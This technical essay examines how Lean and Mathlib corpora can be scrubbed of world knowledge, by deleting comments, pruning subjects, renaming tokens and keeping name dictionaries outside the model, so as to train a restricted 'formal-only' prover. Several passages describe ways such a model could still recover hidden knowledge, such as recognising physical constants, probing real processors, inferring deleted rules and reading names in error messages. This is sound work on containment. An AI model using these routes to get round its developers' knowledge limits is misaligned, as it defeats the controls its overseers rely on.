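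Numbers can also act as labels. Anyone who knows the speed of light will recognise 299792458 in the renamed file of physical constants. A random nine-digit number has a one in 900 million chance of matching it, and the file contains six other constants. A formal-only model would have no mathematical explanation for this unusual number.

A formal-only prover that had learned renamed models of several processors could identify the chip it is using if it could run instructions on it. RISC-V, Arm and Intel chips treat division by zero differently, so dividing 7 by 0 would show which of the three it is using. That single observation could link a complete instruction set to a real machine without any English.

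Deleting a definition does not always remove its content either. In another of their tasks, Treutlein and colleagues gave several variables hidden values of 0 or 1. The training data showed only whether various sums of these variables were odd or even. GPT-3.5 learned to give the correct values an average probability of 80%. This inference requires no facts about the world, so a formal-only model might be able to make it too. If someone deleted RISC-V's rule for division by zero but kept a theorem that depends on the answer being −1, the model could learn the rule from the theorem.

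Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially for complicated facts, and thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. They also used data designed for the purpose, whereas clues in an ordinary corpus are mixed with much irrelevant text. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and current models are far more capable than either.

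### What renaming removes, and for whom

Renaming affects the four classes of world knowledge differently. The table covers the case where all comments and quoted text are also deleted.

| Class | Reader with outside knowledge | Formal-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical culture | Disguised: recognising a famous theorem brings back its name and history | Removed |
| Physical facts | Disguised: constants and groups of related formulas often identify the subject | Formulas and numbers remain, but not the information that they describe nature |
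| Human institutions and behaviour | Disguised if the rules are distinctive, as in an auction | The rules remain, but not the information that people follow them |
| Real computers and software | Barely disguised | A working description remains, and the model could use it on a real machine |

Renaming hides the most from a knowledgeable reader when a theory is short, unpublished and free of distinctive numbers, as with the kinetic energy formula renamed to ½*ab*². It hides the least in a processor model, which has to specify exactly what the chip does. Keeping that information even from a formal-only model requires leaving the file out of the corpus.

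## How a corpus can be scrubbed, step by step

Deleting the comments from a Lean library is easy and breaks very little. Renaming is harder because many of the tools that process source files depend on particular names, even though the kernel accepts almost any. A developer can avoid most of these problems by renaming the elaborated terms instead, but these take up roughly fifty times as much space as the source.

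The example is a small theorem adapted from Mathlib's documentation of `to_additive`, the tag that turns theorems about multiplication into theorems about addition.

```lean
/- Copyright (c) 2026 … Authors: … -/

/-- The order of two factors doesn't matter. -/
@[to_additive /-- The order of two summands doesn't matter. -/]
theorem mul_swap {M} [CommSemigroup M] (a b : M) : a * b = b * a :=
  mul_comm a b
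```

`CommSemigroup M` means that `M` has an associative and commutative multiplication. The proof only cites a theorem that Mathlib already contains.

### Deleting the comments

```lean
@[to_additive]
theorem mul_swap {M} [CommSemigroup M] (a b : M) : a * b = b * a :=
  mul_comm a b
```

This removes the authors, the licence and both English sentences, but leaves all the English in the names. The second of those sentences was inside the tag, so a program that looked for docstrings only above the theorem would have missed it.

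Nearly every file still compiles without its comments, except those containing commands that need a comment to work. `add_decl_doc` attaches a docstring to an existing declaration and is a syntax error without one. `#guard_msgs`, which Mathlib's tests rely on, compares Lean's output with a message in the comment above it. A scrubber can delete these commands along with their comments.

### Leaving out whole subjects

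The theorem about multiplication is pure algebra, so this step leaves it unchanged. Mathlib's *Birthday Problem*, which proves that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, is harder to scrub. In the formal statement, `Fin 23 → Fin 365` stands for all the ways to give 23 people a birthday, and replacing the plain arrow with a hooked one restricts these to the ways without repetition. Fewer than half of the ways avoid repetition for 23 people, but more than half do for 22. Renaming could remove the word "birthday" but not the number 365, which is the number of days in a year on Earth and determines the 23 by calculation. To remove 365, a developer has to delete the theorem, and the corpus may contain more than one version of it. Bulwahn (2007), in *A Formulation of the Birthday Paradox*, proved a similar result in Isabelle that also contains both numbers.

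A developer can safely delete a declaration only if no remaining declaration depends on it, so the remaining library must be closed under dependency.

1. Mark the unwanted declarations.
2. Follow the links backwards and mark everything that uses a marked declaration, directly or through others.
3. If this marks a theorem worth keeping, look for a proof that avoids the unwanted declarations.
4. Delete whatever is still marked and compile the rest.

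For a formalized domain such as physics, the second step should usually mark little outside the domain, because the algebra that physics builds on doesn't depend on physics. In the version of Mathlib that Li and colleagues analysed, 44.8% of the theorems are not cited by any other declaration, so a developer could delete any of these without affecting the rest.

Folders and namespaces are not self-contained subjects, so deleting by either is a poor substitute for marking. A namespace is the part of a name before the last dot, such as `Nat` in `Nat.add_comm`. In Li and colleagues' graph of 308,129 declarations and 8.4 million links, 50.9% of the links cross from one namespace to another. Of the import links between files, 37.1% cross top-level folders. *The Network Structure of Mathlib 4*, a later reconstruction that counts more kinds of links and includes nine other projects, reports that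 78% of links cross namespaces.

These percentages overstate how entangled the subjects are, because a crossing link causes a problem only if it leads from something a developer keeps to something they delete. For example, `Nat.lt_irrefl`, the theorem that no natural number is less than itself, links to the namespace `LT` only because `LT.lt` provides the sign <, which nobody would delete.

Still, the folders are a poor guide to which declarations depend on each other. Li and colleagues also grouped declarations by how heavily they cite one another, then compared the groupings on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Folders and namespaces matched each other at 0.71, but the groups based on citations matched at only 0.34. All but 75 of the declarations belong to a single connected network, so there is also no large isolated group to remove.

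Scrubbing by declaration rather than by file also preserves more of the library. For a typical import, a file uses only 1.6% of the declarations in the file it imports. If a useful theorem needs two general lemmas from a file about auctions, a developer can keep those lemmas and drop the declarations about auctions.

### Replacing the names of variables

```lean
@[to_additive]
theorem mul_swap {v1} [CommSemigroup v1] (v2 v3 : v1) : v2 * v3 = v3 * v2 :=
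  mul_comm v2 v3
```

Lean's kernel identifies variables by position, using de Bruijn indices. Its source language has no notation for these indices, so a scrubbed source file has to number the variables in the order they appear.

This step removes almost nothing of interest in algebra, but it matters more in a formalized domain, where a variable might be called `bidder`. All other names stay.

Renaming a theorem's variables breaks other parts of the library that refer to them by name. Another proof might contain `mul_swap (a := c)`, and the `to_additive` options for renaming and reordering variables also use their names. The scrubber has to change these references too.

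### One token for each name

Consistent renaming gives every constant, theorem and module its own token:

```lean
@[to_additive t902]
theorem t417 {v1} [t52 v1] (v2 v3 : v1) : v2 * v3 = v3 * v2 :=
  t416 v2 v3
```

This removes the English in the names. The multiplication sign stays, and so do Lean's own words, `theorem` and `to_additive`.

The kernel accepts the renamed library because it uses names only to look up declarations and to check whether two names are the same. Suppose the renaming *r* never gives two different names the same token. Where the kernel used to look up `mul_comm`, it now looks up *r*(`mul_comm`), which is `t416`, and finds the same declaration with its contents renamed. Comparing two names also gives the same result as before. Each step of the check therefore succeeds exactly when it did in the original library.

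The first of this argument's three conditions is that no two names may become one. A similar problem arose by accident in December 2025. Xue (2025), in *docs for kernel type checking rules for Lean.Expr*, asked why a checker was failing on exported libraries. Chris Bailey replied that a new Mathlib feature had introduced names containing spaces, which the export format of the time could not handle. The exporter therefore wrote names incorrectly when they differed only in their spaces, and the checker stopped.

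The second condition is that the built-in names must stay. In the same thread, Bailey traced another error to changes in how the kernel treats quoted text and the built-in name `String.mk`. The main version of the checker did not yet support those changes.

The third condition exists because the kernel builds some names itself. When someone defines a new type, the kernel adds a rule for reasoning about its members case by case, and names the rule by adding `.rec` to the type's name. If the type is renamed `t1`, the rule has to be renamed `t1.rec`.

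A developer can confirm that a renaming worked by rechecking the whole corpus. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, which compares proof checkers on all of Mathlib, the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes and the fastest checker takes 63 seconds.

### Why the source files resist

The kernel only checks terms, so a renamed source file has to get through the parser, the elaborator and the tactics first. Several of these use names for more than lookup.

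If `h` is a proof that *a* = *b*, then `h.symm` is a proof that *b* = *a*. Lean looks up `Eq.symm` because `h` proves an equality, whose internal name is `Eq`. Mathlib uses this shorthand constantly. A scrubber therefore has to rename each part of a name separately, so that `Nat.Prime.two_le` becomes something like `Nat.t6.t81`. The new name still shows which definition the theorem belongs to.

`to_additive` generates a new name from an existing one. According to Mathlib's documentation, the tag splits the existing name into words and translates each with a dictionary, in which `HMul` becomes `HAdd` and `Inv` becomes `Neg`. A second dictionary corrects awkward results. But `t417` contains no word to translate, so the new name would be the same as the old one, which `to_additive` rejects as a precaution. The renamed example therefore specifies `t902`. Li and colleagues counted 13,664 declarations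 with this tag, and a scrubber would have to provide an explicit name wherever the author had not. Mathlib uses the same machinery for the `to_dual` tag.

The tag `simps` causes a different problem because it builds lemma names from the name of a definition. In the example from Mathlib's *Simps attribute*, `foo` is the pair (1, 2), and `simps` generates the lemma `foo_fst`, which states that the first member is 1. If a scrubber renames `foo` to `t3` and `foo_fst` to `t88`, `simps` will generate `t3_fst`, and every proof that cites `t88` will fail. `simps` also looks for special instructions under names with a fixed pattern, in which the scrubber has to keep the word `Simps`. The documentation on LeanSearch, a search engine for Mathlib, gives the example `Equiv.Simps.invFun`.

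Renaming can break a proof just by changing the alphabetical order of constants. The tactic `simp` simplifies expressions, and it would run forever if it kept using *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* to swap the same two terms. It therefore swaps them only if the result comes earlier in a fixed order, which for constants is alphabetical. For example, if a library has constants `c` and `d`, `simp` turns `d + c` into `c + d`. If `c` is renamed `t9` and `d` is renamed `t2`, `simp` instead turns `t9 + t2` into `t2 + t9`, and a later step that relies on the old order may fail.

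Four other kinds of text need their own treatment.

- Notation such as `*` is connected to a definition by a rule in the parser. A scrubber can replace `x * y` with an ordinary function and its inputs, but long formulas become hard to read.
- Tactic names such as `ring` and `exact` are part of the language. They reveal little about the world, so it makes sense to leave them alone. However, tactics are programs that cite lemmas by name, and the scrubber has to update those citations.
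- Quoted text can affect whether a theorem is true. If a theorem states that the text "spy" has three characters, replacing the text with "t7" makes it false.
- Error messages come from Lean while it runs. If a prover trains by trying proofs and reading Lean's replies, it will see English sentences even if the library contains none. Replacing each kind of message with a number would prevent this.

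Fixing all of this for a library the size of Mathlib would be a substantial project, though much of it could be automated. It would be simpler to compile the original library and rename the results, because `to_additive`, `simps` and the other tools will already have run.

### New tokens for each example

Per-example renaming changes the tokens every time the theorem appears in training:

```lean
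-- the first time
theorem q81 {v1} [q12 v1] (v2 v3 : v1) : q5 v2 v3 = q5 v3 v2 := q60 v2 v3
-- the next time
theorem q33 {v1} [q75 v1] (v2 v3 : v1) : q92 v2 v3 = q92 v3 v2 := q4 v2 v3
```

The multiplication sign has to be removed too, leaving only the shape of the statement and proof. Otherwise the model would recognise multiplication every time.

This example alone is useless for training, because a model can't tell from it that `q60` is the commutative law. The developer has to include the statement of `q60` and the definitions of the other tokens, much as ENIGMA Anonymous received the axioms with each problem. This makes the examples long, because each declaration in Li and colleagues' graph directly uses an average of 27 others (the number of links divided by the number of declarations), and those depend on more. The examples also no longer form a library, so the developer has to keep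 a key for each one and translate the tokens back to check an answer.

A compromise would be to keep the same tokens for basic mathematics and draw new ones only for definitions from formalized domains. The prover could then learn how addition behaves but would find it harder to connect one auction with another.

### Keeping only the elaborated terms

After elaboration and consistent renaming, the theorem looks roughly like this:

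```
t417 : ∀ Type, ∀ (t52 #0), ∀ #1, ∀ #2,
         Eq #3 (t5 #3 #3 #3 I #1 #0) (t5 #3 #3 #3 I #0 #1)
     := fun … => t416 #3 (t9 #3 #2) #1 #0

where I stands for  t6 #3 (t7 #3 (t8 #3 #2))
```

The type of the next variable follows each ∀. On the second line, #1 and #0 are the old *a* and *b*, `t5` is multiplication, and `I` specifies which multiplication to use. Equality keeps its built-in name. The version about addition, `t902`, is now a separate declaration.

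At this point the corpus has no notation, tactics or tags, but it still has numbers, quoted text and all the rules of any formalized auction or processor that the developer didn't delete. The main loss is the proof as a person wrote it. A prover trained on the remaining proof terms would have to produce complete terms, because its training data would contain no tactics.

Developers can get elaborated terms from lean4export, Lean's official exporter, but the files it produces are not scrubbed. An older specification, *export format*, shows this with a function that takes a type *A* and a member *a* of that type and returns *a*. The notes on the right are additions.

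```
1 #NS 0 A          name 1 is "A"
2 #NS 1 a          name 2 is "a", filed under name 1
1 #US 0            universe level 1
1 #ES 1            expression 1: Type
2 #EV 0            expression 2: the nearest variable, #0
3 #EL #BD 2 2 2    expression 3: a function of "a" that returns #0
4 #EL #BI 1 1 3    expression 4: a function of "A" that returns expression 3
```

The function uses only the position #0, but the file still stores both variable names. It also stores the names of constants, such as `Prod` in the sample from Reservoir's *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4*. *Export format*, a chapter of *Type Checking in Lean 4*, describes current versions as using a format based on JSON, a common format for structured data. According to the description of WuProver's *lean4export*, a copy of the exporter, it omits some annotations by default because they should not affect the check.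 To scrub an export, a developer still has to blank out the variable names and rename the constants.

The exporter can also add world knowledge, because by default it includes everything the chosen files depend on. Mathlib's tactics depend on Lean's own program code, which came to 131,241 declarations when Xue exported it separately. A complete export of Mathlib would include a good deal of real software, with quoted error messages and file-handling functions. But WuProver notes that the exporter also accepts a list of declarations. If a developer lists only mathematical theorems, the export should leave out most of Lean's program code, because a finished proof doesn't refer to the tactics that produced it.

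### Why the export is so large

The Mathlib export in the Lean Kernel Arena is 5.9 GB and has 112.1 million lines, about 47 times as many as Asher and Pellegrino counted in the source. The line counts are not comparable, because a line of source can contain a whole theorem, whereas a line of the export usually adds one name or one piece of an expression. The small function above takes seven lines in the export. Comparing characters is fairer but happens to give a similar ratio. If source lines average 50 characters, Mathlib's source is about 120 MB, or about a fiftieth the size of the export.

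Several things cause the growth, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes. Elaboration fills in what the author left out. Even writing a number requires a reference to `OfNat.ofNat`, which 89,936 declarations in Li and colleagues' graph cite. Tactics also expand into longer proofs. A mathematician would prove that *a* + (*b* + *c*) = *b* + (*a* + *c*) by citing the commutative and associative laws, but the finished proof also cites six other declarations about equality and addition. The export also contains every lemma that `to_additive` and `simps` generated, as well as everything Mathlib depends on.

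If a token covers two or three characters of this format, the export has 2 to 3 billion tokens, against the earlier estimate of 30 million for the source. One pass through the export would therefore take 65 to 100 times as much computation. This is feasible, since Aryabumi and colleagues trained each of their code models on 200 billion tokens.

A bigger problem is that each line refers to earlier ones by number, and an earlier line can be millions of lines back, too far for a model to read both at once. A developer could replace each reference with the full expression, but the result can become enormous. Suppose the first expression is *x* + *x*, and each later one adds the previous expression to itself. The file needs only a few lines for each step, but after 30 steps the full expression contains 2³⁰ copies of *x*, over a billion. A practical training set would have to keep some abbreviations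 within each theorem, like the `I` in the example.

### Libraries without descriptive names

People have built large libraries without descriptive theorem names.

| Naming scheme | Example | What users gained | What they lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters (Flyspeck) | `HOJODCM` | No need to invent names | Any clue to what the theorem states |
| File and number (Mizar) | `WAYBEL34:67` | Automatic names that show where to look | Any clue beyond the general subject |
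| Recursive hashes (Josef Urban's proposal of 2011) | A code computed from the content | Identical content gets the same name everywhere | Readability, and stable names when a definition changes |
| Compressed labels (Metamath) | `2p2e4` | Names that are quick to type | Clarity for newcomers, who must learn the abbreviations |

Of these schemes, only the random letters and hashes remove all English meaning from the names. Metamath's labels are still descriptive: `2p2e4` abbreviates "2 plus 2 equals 4". `WAYBEL` stands for "way below", a relation in the mathematics of ordered sets.

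Aspinall and Kaliszyk compare random and numbered names to the lemma numbers in a textbook, which are short but unhelpful. They hoped to try their naming program on Flyspeck, yet Flyspeck had managed to prove the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, without it. Its users could manage because only the theorems had random names. The definitions kept readable names, so anyone who looked up `HOJODCM` could understand the statement. These libraries show that people can work without meaningful theorem names, but provide no evidence that they could work without meaningful names for definitions.

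For scrubbing, random tokens are safer than Urban's hashes, which anyone with the public library could look up unless they included a secret key.

### The dictionary people need

Users of a prover need readable names, even if the prover itself may not, because they have to judge whether a statement means what they intended. Carneiro (2022) noticed that the Lean community's list of 100 famous theorems gave the wrong statement for the birthday problem. The listed statement was a general formula for the number of ways to assign different items, and it contained neither 23 nor 365. Someone replied that the full theorem was in a separate file. Anyone familiar with Lean could see at a glance that the listed statement was wrong, but in a renamed library they would first have had to work out what the tokens stood for.

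A scrubbed prover therefore needs a dictionary outside the model, to be used like this:

1. A person writes a statement in ordinary Lean.
2. A program replaces the names with the prover's tokens.
3. The prover returns a proof written in tokens.
4. The program restores the names, and the kernel checks the proof against the person's original statement.

Nobody has to trust the dictionary, because a mistake in it can only make the final check fail. *Export format* describes a similar arrangement for exported files, in which users don't have to trust the exporter because a checker verifies the declarations and a pretty printer displays them in readable form. The protection is weaker when a prover introduces its own definitions, because they have no entry in the dictionary and a person has to read and name them.

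Keeping names separate from proofs has precedents. OpenTheory, a format for sharing proofs between proof assistants, has standard names for definitions but none for theorems. Leslie-Hurd (2017), in *reuse lemmas in article format*, explains that each proof assistant has to supply its own theorem names. For HOL Light, he added one file that maps the names of definitions and another that lists theorems with their HOL Light names. A program can then recover a theorem's name by comparing its statement with those in the second file.

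When volunteers moved Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, they changed many of its names and used `#align` commands to record which new name belonged to each old one. The names of lemmas generated by `simps` were harder to track because they appeared nowhere in the source. Mathlib's *feat(tactic/simps): store generated lemmas in attribute* made `simps` store these names so that the translation program could use them. A scrubber would need the same information.

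The translated questions can bring world knowledge back. Suppose a company wants a proof that bidders in its new auction never pay more than they bid. The dictionary has tokens for real numbers and ≤, but none for `bidder` or `payment`, because the company has only just defined them. If the program leaves unknown names unchanged, the prover receives both words. To prevent this, the program has to replace every unfamiliar name, delete the comments, and reject any quoted text it can't safely change. Even then, the prover receives the rules of the auction, because the proof depends on them.

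Lean's replies can also reveal the original names to the prover, because the kernel checks the proof in the original library and the error message for a failed proof contains those names. The program has to translate the message before returning it, or report only that the proof failed. Developers would also have to translate any questions and answers they saved for further training, and keep the dictionary out of the training data and any files the prover can read.
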